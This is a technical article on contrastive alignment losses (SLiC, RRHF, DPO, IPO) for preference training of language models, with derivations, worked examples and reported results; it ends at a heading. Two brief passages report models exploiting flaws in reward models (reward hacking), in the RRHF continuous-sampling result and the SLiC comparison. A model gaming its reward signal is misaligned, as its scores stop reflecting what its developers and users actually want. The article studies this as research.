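# Contrastive alignment losses (SLiC, RRHF, DPO) and the mismatch between preference samples and the target policy

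## Preference pairs, reward models and the policy being sought

Contrastive alignment losses are training objectives that make a language model more likely to produce the better of two ranked responses relative to the worse one, without a reinforcement learning loop. The rankings come from people or other models. The best-known losses are Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which entered the literature on human feedback around 2023. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest version November 2026), Lambert (2025) still recommends these kinds of methods as the starting point for most practitioners, but reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better.

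The ranked responses usually come from an older model, a different model, or the model before preference training. The policy that training is meant to produce would give a different mix of responses. The open question about these losses is how much this mismatch matters and how to correct it.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) is the product of these:

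π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 has probability 0.05 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.92 − 1.39 = −3.00. Each term is at most zero, so long responses tend to have very low log-probabilities whatever their quality.

A model viewed as a distribution over responses is called a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning and fits language models fairly closely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

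A freshly pretrained model continues text and may not answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model asked about the capital of France might go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses to prompts. It uses the pretraining loss, the negative log-probability of each next token, but leaves out the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. SFT only raises the probability of responses worth imitating and cannot use the information that one response is worse than another. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model, π_sft, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, against which later losses measure change.

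### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred (y_w) and the other as dispreferred (y_l). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which became standard. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for 33,000 prompts, they had labellers rank between four and nine model responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each task yielded between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, a model trained on them overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one batch element.

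The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The labels are also relative. Lambert points out that the preferred response is often better than the alternative without being correct. In many popular datasets, a strong language model now judges the responses instead of a person.

The sampling distribution, μ, is whatever produced the responses. For InstructGPT, most responses came from the supervised models and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. In other cases, μ can be much harder to identify. For one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each of which ends in two responses from a large language model whose identity they did not know.

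### From choices to scores

A pair records only which response won. To turn many such records into a score, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. For a sense of scale: if every pair had the same gap and labellers chose independently, InstructGPT's 73% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

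The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no preference, so preference pairs can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, however many are collected. Ouyang and colleagues set this level by shifting their rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. The usual construction takes a language model and replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average, over the dataset, of

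−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the network scores the preferred response one point above the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scores the preferred response one point below, the loss is 1.31. The gradient raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, strongly when the order is wrong and more weakly as the correct gap widens. The resulting scores are useful but far from perfect. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training data and 69.6% of those made by held-out labellers.

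### The objective and its exact solution

The obvious next step is to train the policy to collect as much reward as possible. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it saw in training, and a policy free to move anywhere can end up where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference model:

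maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues credit to earlier work and derive in an appendix. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign gives an equivalent task, to minimise the average under π of

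log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the quantity above in terms of π* gives KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π, and it is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and it is the *target policy* of preference training.

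The formula is easy to read: take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescale. It follows that π* can never produce a response to which the reference model gives probability zero. Using the formula is harder, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. The ratio between two responses escapes the difficulty, since Z(x) cancels:

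π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

and DPO builds its loss on this cancellation.

Before that, researchers usually sought π* with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. The model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty of β times the log ratio to the reference model is subtracted from each score. Small, clipped updates then make the high-scoring responses more likely. PPO requires generating text throughout training with several large models in memory, including a critic that estimates expected reward. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) say these computational demands and unstable training drove the search for simpler losses.

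### An example with four responses

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, that the SFT model is the reference model, and that β = 1.

| Response | SFT probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Probability × exp(r) | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 20.086 | 1.004 | 0.293 |
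| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z ≈ 3.43 | 1.000 |

The last column is the fifth column divided by Z. D has the highest reward, but C is the most probable response under the target policy. This is because C starts out three times as likely as D, and at β = 1 one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by only 2.72.

The average reward rises from 0.75 under the SFT model to 1.76 under the target policy. The target policy's divergence from the SFT model is 0.53, so its objective is 1.23, which equals log Z. A policy that always answered D would have a reward of 3 and a divergence of log 20, also about 3, so its objective would be roughly zero. This is worse than the SFT model's objective of 0.75, which has no divergence to subtract.

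Lowering β reduces the penalty for diverging from the SFT model. At β = 0.5 the target probabilities are 0.016, 0.071, 0.264 and 0.649, and at β = 0.1 the probability of D exceeds 99.9%. As β approaches zero, the target policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, provided the reference model gives that response nonzero probability. As β increases, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, Z approaches 1, and the target policy approaches the SFT model. At β = 10 the two are already close, with target probabilities of 0.462, 0.306, 0.169 and 0.062.

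### On-policy and online are different things

Training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source. It is *online* when new responses are collected and labelled during training, and *offline* when the dataset is complete before training starts.

The online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions often coincide, and authors often merge them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, contrasts "online" learning on samples from the current policy with "offline" learning on fixed samples from the reference model, which varies both distinctions at once. But either can vary without the other. A training run that keeps collecting new responses from a different, stronger model and has them ranked as it goes is online and off-policy throughout. A fixed dataset of responses from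 π_sft is offline, yet it is on-policy for the first update, when the policy still equals π_sft, and off-policy afterward because the policy has changed. General reinforcement learning also separates the two distinctions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) observes that off-policy methods often go on collecting data online, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines "online" by fresh experience alone, with no requirement about speed.

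The terms "on-policy" and "target policy" also have more than one meaning. Lambert notes that people who build preference datasets use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models, so a dataset with that label may contain nothing from the exact model being trained. In reinforcement learning textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), "target policy" means whichever policy is being learned, while the data come from a "behavior policy". In preference training, by contrast, the target policy π* is a fixed distribution that nobody has access to.

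There are therefore two separate gaps, one between μ and the model in training and one between μ and π*. On-policy sampling closes the first but can leave the second large. In the four-response example, D makes up 5% of fresh samples at the start of training but would make up almost 30% of samples from the target policy.

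## SLiC and RRHF: ranking responses by their likelihood

SLiC and RRHF score each response by its log-probability under the model and train the model to score better responses higher than worse ones, without using the exact formula for the target policy π*. This makes both methods simple, but it also means that their ranking losses specify only the order of the sampled responses, not how probable each one should be.

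### From summaries to human preferences

The idea of ranking responses by their likelihood comes from summarisation. Summarisation datasets usually contain one human-written summary per article, so a fine-tuned model never learns which of two imperfect summaries is better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *BRIO* by having BART, a pretrained summarisation model, generate candidate summaries of news articles. For each article, they compared the candidates with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the human summary. BART gave the higher-scoring candidate the higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

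Their remedy was to fine-tune on ranked candidates. BART generated 16 summaries per article, ROUGE put them in order from S₁ (best) to S₁₆ (worst), and training minimised

Σ_{i<j} max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + (j − i)λ)

where f(S) is the summary's log-probability divided by a power of its length. This is a *hinge loss*: it is zero once the better candidate leads by the required margin, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The margin grows with the difference in rank. After training, the model put the better candidate first 79.6% of the time.

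A model trained with the ranking loss alone could not generate usable summaries, so Liu and colleagues added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the human summary. They got the best results by weighting the ranking loss 100 times as heavily as the fine-tuning loss, which raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail news articles from 44.3 to 47.8. A second round of training, with new candidates from the trained model, added only 0.2 points.

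Some human summaries in this dataset contain the phrase "click here", left over from web pages. BART copied the phrase into 96 of its test summaries, but the BRIO model never used it, probably because candidates containing it rarely ranked well, which taught the model to avoid it.

Later in 2022, *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al.) introduced SLiC as a third training stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues sampled candidates from the fine-tuned model and ranked them by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the human text. They compared four losses. A hinge loss on single pairs, with a fixed margin and no division by length, improved average ROUGE by 4.3% over the fine-tuned model. Making the margin proportional to the difference in similarity gave 3.6%, and both BRIO's list-wise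 loss and a loss that maximised expected similarity gave 3.5%. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences in similarity. The gaps between the losses are small, but if the conclusion holds, it is convenient for human feedback, because a preference pair records only an order.

### The SLiC-HF loss

Both of these methods need a human-written text to decide which candidate is better. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, let human preferences decide instead. For a preference pair, their loss is

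L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_t|x)

The first term is the hinge loss with margin δ. The second is the fine-tuning loss on a target response y_t, weighted by λ. This second term keeps the policy near the SFT model without keeping a second model in memory. The target can be a human-written response or the best of the model's own samples, and this choice made little difference in the experiments.

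As long as the preferred response's log-probability leads by less than δ, the gradient is

∇L = −∇log π(y_w|x) + ∇log π(y_l|x) − λ∇log π(y_t|x)

so a step of gradient descent raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the other's. Once the lead exceeds δ, the first two terms vanish and only the fine-tuning term remains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes this as an indicator that switches between one and zero. A pair that misses the margin by 0.01 therefore has the same weight as a pair that misses it by 50. The reward-model loss has no such cutoff.

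Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred response is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the dispreferred one. The pair can start contributing again if updates from other pairs bring the ratio back below that.

Later papers often use the name SLiC for a variant that measures each log-probability relative to the reference model, as in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024).

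### The RRHF loss

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, kept more of BRIO. For each prompt they take k responses from any mix of sources, such as the model itself, other models or people. A reward model or a human gives each response a reward r_i. The policy's own score for a response is its average log-probability per token:

p_i = log π(y_i|x) / |y_i|

The ranking loss covers every pair of responses with different rewards:

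L_rank = Σ_{r_i<r_j} max(0, p_i − p_j)

Six responses give up to 15 pairs. The loss has no margin, so a pair stops contributing once the model scores the better response as high as the worse one. Yuan and colleagues dropped BRIO's margin because it took time to tune and they got good results without it.

The total loss is L_rank + L_ft, where L_ft = −log π(y_best|x) is the fine-tuning loss on the response with the highest reward. The two terms have equal weight, but as written they are on different scales because L_ft sums over tokens, while the scores in L_rank are averages. For a best response of 30 tokens, the fine-tuning term acts on each token with weight 1, and each violated pair adds only 1/30. An implementation that averaged both terms would give the ranking loss far more influence. BRIO's results suggested weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking loss, but these made RRHF worse in preliminary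 tests.

RRHF has no KL penalty, so the fine-tuning term is the only part of the loss that anchors the policy. Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF doesn't need the penalty because it draws its samples before training, whereas in PPO the model that generates the samples keeps changing.

### One pair under both losses

Suppose the current policy gives these probabilities to a preference pair:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred |
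|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 30 | 20 |
| Log-probability | −42 | −40 |
| Average per token | −1.4 | −2.0 |

With δ = 1, SLiC's hinge term is max(0, 1 + 42 − 40) = 3. RRHF's ranking loss is max(0, −2.0 + 1.4) = 0, because −1.4 exceeds −2.0. If only the preferred response's log-probability changed, it would have to rise from −42 to −39 to bring the SLiC term to zero. This is an increase of 0.1 per token, or about 10% more probability for each of the 30 tokens.

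If people instead prefer the short response, SLiC's term becomes max(0, 1 + 40 − 42) = 0 and RRHF's becomes max(0, −1.4 + 2.0) = 0.6. Whichever response people prefer, only one of the two terms changes the policy.

SLiC compares total log-probabilities, so long responses start at a disadvantage. A pair usually starts with a large loss if people preferred the longer response, but if they preferred the shorter one, it often meets the margin from the start and contributes nothing. Pairs in which the longer response won therefore have a disproportionate influence on training, which can push the policy towards long responses.

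Averaging removes the handicap but creates two other problems. First, predictable filler raises the average. If the dispreferred response gained ten tokens with log-probability −0.1 each, its average would rise to −41/30 ≈ −1.37, above the preferred response's average, even though its content had not improved. Second, a model sampling from its own distribution produces whole responses in proportion to their total probability, not their average log-probability. In the original pair, where RRHF's ranking loss is zero, the policy would still give the dispreferred response e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the preferred one.

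Neither loss leads to the target policy π*, even with perfect labels. In the earlier example with four responses, D had a higher reward than C but a slightly lower probability under π* (0.293 against 0.323). For a pair with D preferred to C, π* has a SLiC hinge term of about 1.10. If the two responses are equally long, its RRHF ranking loss is also positive, so both losses would push a policy that had reached π* away from it.

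Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, later tested the choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities more directly. They used the same average as RRHF, but with a logistic loss and a margin, and evaluated their models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a baseline model's. Replacing the average with the sum lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another, and made the outputs long and repetitive. SLiC-HF uses the same unnormalised sum, though its fine-tuning term may protect it from failing this badly.

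The evidence on length normalisation is mixed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that it clearly lowered scores on two benchmarks for a DPO variant that compares the policy with a reference model. Practice also varies. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small model, describes using a per-token average to keep length differences out of the reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the plain sum is still more common in production.

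SLiC's hinge has performed better in later work than SLiC-HF as a whole. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined the hinge and its margin with RRHF's average. The resulting loss differs from SimPO's mainly in using a hinge instead of a logistic function. Compared with SimPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.6% to 57.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 72.4% to 73.6% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In one run, the share of pairs beyond the margin, which no longer affected training, grew from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. Ignoring about half the pairs at a time evidently did no harm. SLiC-HF scored only 33.9% and 65.1% on the same two models, so its weakness probably lies in the unnormalised score or the fine-tuning term.

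### SLiC-HF on Reddit summaries

The original 2023 experiments with both methods used models that are small by current standards. Meng and colleagues found that both methods trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 when used on newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The 2023 experiments are still useful here because they varied the source of the responses.

Zhao and colleagues worked with Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries. It has 117,000 training posts with human-written summaries, plus 64,000 human preferences between summaries from several models. Their policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, which had produced none of the summaries in those pairs. They tried two sources of training pairs:

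- **Direct:** the human preference pairs as they are.
- **Sample-and-rank:** the SFT model writes eight summaries of each post, and a model trained on the human preferences ranks them.

They trained two such models, a reward model and a ranking model, each with 11 billion parameters. The reward model read a single summary and predicted the word "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" was the summary's score. The ranking model read two summaries and predicted which was better. On held-out human choices, the reward model was right 71.3% of the time and the ranking model 73.2%.

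The ranking model can only compare two summaries at a time, so the team ran a tournament. Eight summaries require four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, which gives seven preference pairs. Comparing every summary with every other would take 28 comparisons. The winner is the preferred response in three pairs, and every other summary loses exactly once. The drawback is that if the second-best summary is compared with the best one in the first round, it appears in the training data only as a dispreferred response.

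The main measure was how often the ranking model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one.

| Training | Ranker win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| More fine-tuning, on the preferred summaries from the human pairs | 51.65% | 31.2 |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of eight samples (ranking model) | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.92% | 41.0 |
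| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (reward model) | 82.42% | 38.4 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (ranking model) | 86.21% | 38.0 |

The clearest result is that training on the dispreferred responses helps. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses in the human data scored 51.65%, while SLiC-HF scored 82.92% using both the preferred and dispreferred responses.

The table gives much less evidence about where the responses should come from, and its win rates show no clear advantage for the SFT model's own samples over other models' summaries. Sample-and-rank with the ranking model beat the direct version by about three points, but the same ranking model had labelled the training pairs and judged the results. When the reward model supplied the labels, sample-and-rank scored half a point below the direct version.

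The direct version's behaviour during training is better evidence of a mismatch problem. Its hinge loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected, from before the summaries had grown too long. Sample-and-rank converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause was that the other models' summaries were too unlike the policy's own. Both versions used the same loss, so the unnormalised log-probability can't be the whole explanation. But the pairs also differed in who labelled them, and perhaps in how often the longer summary won, and the experiment didn't separate these factors.

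Human raters confirmed the improvement over fine-tuning. Comparing four summaries for each of 100 posts, they chose the sample-and-rank summary as the best 73% of the time, the human-written summary 13%, and the summaries from the SFT model and the further fine-tuned model 5% each.

The team also compared their summaries with existing ones from a 6-billion-parameter model that earlier researchers had trained with PPO on the same human feedback. The SFT models behind the two methods were about equally good. Raters preferred sample-and-rank with the ranking model to PPO by 66% to 34%. With the reward model, the result was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer, at 37 to 38 words against 33, and at matched lengths the two methods did about equally well. SLiC-HF also had the advantage of a larger ranker, with 11 billion parameters against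 6 billion for the PPO model's reward model. Overall, SLiC-HF seems to have matched this PPO model with a much smaller policy and about a quarter of the memory for model weights that PPO would need at the same policy size.

Sampling 64 candidates per post instead of eight raised the win rate only from 86.2% to 86.4%. A larger policy, with 11 billion parameters, reached 96.1%, again with the ranking model as judge.

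### RRHF with and without the model's own samples

Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They started from three models: LLaMA, a pretrained model; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and a copy of Alpaca fine-tuned further on the dataset's preferred responses. The same public reward model ranked the responses for training and scored the results. Its scores here are mostly negative, and higher is better.

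One condition used only the preferred and dispreferred responses from the dataset. Another added four samples from the starting model, drawn with a search method that favours variety.

| Starting model | Before RRHF | Dataset responses only | Own samples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.31 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca, further fine-tuned | −1.46 | −1.31 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.31 | −1.02 |

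With the dataset responses alone, all three models ended at −1.31. Alpaca got worse, since it had started at −1.18. It reached about −1.02 when its own samples were added to the dataset responses, and −1.08 with only its own samples.

The quality of the responses explains all three rows better than their source does, which weakens the apparent case for on-policy data. LLaMA's own samples were just as on-policy at the start of training, yet adding them didn't help, apparently because they were poor. The number of responses also changed, from two per prompt to six, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quality or quantity.

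To test whether the ranking loss mattered, the team removed it and trained Alpaca only to imitate the best response for each prompt. The reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, barely above where Alpaca had started. The difference is small but larger than the spread of 0.04 across three runs of the main setup. The ranking loss also made the model's likelihoods agree more often with human preferences. Before training, Alpaca's average log-probability was higher for the human-preferred response in 45% of pairs, which is worse than chance. After RRHF, this rose to 62%, compared with 68% for the reward model's scores.

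In the main comparison, the trained model's reward was slightly below the average reward of the best response to each prompt in its training set: −1.02 against −0.95 for Alpaca with its own samples, −1.34 against −1.27 for LLaMA, and −1.31 against −1.28 for the dataset responses alone. Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as a best-of-n learner, meaning that a single response from the trained model is about as good as the best of the n responses it trained on. This would explain why three different models all reached −1.31, since they had learned from the same two responses per prompt.

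Under this rule, training can't go far beyond the best response already sampled. New samples from the trained model can raise that limit, though with diminishing returns. After a third round, Alpaca's reward had risen to −0.94 and the average reward of the best responses in its training set to −0.65, widening the gap between them from 0.07 to 0.29. Sampling continuously during training raised the reward much further, but partly because the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

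The best responses can come from models other than the one in training. In a final experiment, the team trained a chatbot called Wombat from Alpaca, using five responses per prompt: two from ChatGPT and one each from an older OpenAI model, LLaMA and Alpaca itself. ChatGPT also scored the responses. On a test of 80 questions, Wombat beat Alpaca by 616 points to 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca trained only to imitate ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574, even though four of the five responses Wombat learned from came from other models.

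## DPO as classification against a reference model

DPO uses the exact formula for the target policy π*, which SLiC and RRHF leave out. The formula turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it so that every policy defines a reward, then trained the policy with the loss that others use to train reward models. DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

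### Deriving the loss

The target policy is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the formula goes into the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

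The only unknown on the right is π*. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the π that makes the recorded labels most probable. This means minimising the average, over the dataset, of

L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The quantity r̂ is the *implicit reward*. The DPO loss is the loss used to train a reward model, with r̂ in place of the network's score. It is also the loss for logistic regression, a method for classifying examples into two groups. Here each example is a pair of responses, and the classifier predicts which one was preferred.

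In the earlier example with four responses, the implicit reward recovers the true reward up to a constant. At β = 1, the target policy's probabilities give implicit rewards of −1.23, −0.23, 0.77 and 1.77. The true rewards were 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each implicit reward is lower than the true one by log Z, which is 1.23. This shift changes neither the preferences nor the target policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the same holds for any reward function, provided that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

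The derivation works for any two responses, regardless of who wrote them, so DPO can run on old datasets. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe starts by sampling responses from the reference model, but they expected most users to use a public dataset instead. When the model that generated the dataset is unavailable, they fine-tune a new reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to that model.

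### What one update does

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

A gradient descent step moves the parameters in the direction of the bracketed term, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred response, as in SLiC. The step is weighted by σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), the probability under the implicit reward that the dispreferred response would be preferred. This weight is 0.95 when the dispreferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the preferred response's, and 0.05 when it is 3 lower.

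The reference model is frozen, so it affects the gradient only through this weight. For a given pair, it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The pair from the previous section has log-probabilities of −42 for the preferred response and −40 for the other. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, and so is the margin between them. The loss is therefore log 2 = 0.693, and the weight is one half. These values are the same for every pair in the dataset, whatever the lengths and probabilities of the responses. By contrast, SLiC's hinge term was 3 for this pair and would have been 0 with the labels swapped.

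Suppose training moves the two log-probabilities to −41.5 and −40.5. The log ratios to the reference model are now +0.5 and −0.5. At β = 1, the margin is 1, the loss is 0.313 and the weight is 0.27. At β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the margin is only 0.1 and the weight is still 0.48. A small β lets the policy move much further before the updates shrink.

Without the weight, training can fail badly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x). Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They blame this on minimising the dispreferred response's probability without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective can keep improving forever by making dispreferred responses less likely. Unlikelihood drops the reference model as well as the weight,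 so this failure doesn't show which of the two matters more.

With this weight, DPO did well in the original experiments. In a test on film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the SFT model generated all the pairs. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. On Reddit TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The summarization pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, so DPO evidently tolerated at least a mild mismatch.

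### The losses on one axis

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, put DPO and SLiC in a common framework. Both classify pairs by a margin and differ in how they penalise it. Write the margin as

m = r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)

DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Liu and colleagues proposed replacing it with the hinge loss used in support vector machines, max(0, 1 − m). SLiC's loss has the same hinge shape, but its margin has no reference model. That margin is β(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)), where β is the inverse of SLiC's δ.

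*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives this loss as (m − ½)².

The table gives each loss at several margins. The number in brackets is the push on the margin, which is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. A positive push widens the margin.

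| Margin m | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 4 (1) | 12.25 (7) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 2 (1) | 2.25 (3) |
| 0 | 0.69 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 0.25 (1) |
| 0.5 | 0.47 (0.38) | 0.5 (1) | 0 (0) |
| 1.5 | 0.20 (0.18) | 0 (0) | 1 (−2) |
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0 (0) | 6.25 (−5) |

The hinge column applies to both hinge losses, but the same pair has a different margin under each. At β = 1, the pair with log-probabilities −42 and −40 starts at a margin of 0 with the reference model and −2 without it.

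Once a pair is ranked correctly, the logistic loss keeps widening the margin indefinitely, though with a shrinking gradient. The hinge loss has zero gradient after the margin reaches 1, and IPO reduces the margin if it exceeds 1/2.

Suppose a pair is mislabelled, but the policy has learned the right order from other pairs. The margin for the mislabelled pair is then negative. Under the logistic and hinge losses, the gradient with respect to the margin can't exceed 1 in size, however negative the margin is. Under the squared loss, it grows in proportion to the margin's distance from its target. IPO partly limits this effect because it holds the margins of correctly labelled pairs near one half, so a policy trained with it should seldom have very large margins in either direction.

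It also helps to ask where each loss would settle if many people labelled the same pair and some of them disagreed. Minimising the average loss for that one pair gives these margins:

| Share preferring y_w | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 or more | 0.50 |

Only the logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry reward gap, which is necessary for the policy to approach π*. The hinge loss produces the same margin whether the majority preferring a response is narrow or nearly unanimous.

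In practice this theoretical defect seems to do little harm. Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on human preference pairs with three of these losses. They compared its outputs with the human-written or human-preferred text, using the reward model they had used to select checkpoints and a separate judge, the language model PaLM 2-L.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
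|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with reference (DPO) | 84.4% | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Hinge with reference | 83.9% | 66.6% | 22.9% |
| Hinge without reference (SLiC) | 86.9% | 60.5% | 15.7% |

The two losses that use the reference model score within about a point of each other. On summaries, the hinge loss without it gets the best score from the reward model and clearly the worst from PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The name is slightly odd here, since the policy learned from human labels and the reward model was used only to pick the checkpoint. Summaries that grew too long, as in the SLiC-HF experiments, might explain the result just as well. Liu and colleagues had dropped SLiC's fine-tuning term after finding that it didn't help much, so nothing in this loss held the policy near the SFT model.

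### The objection to unbounded margins

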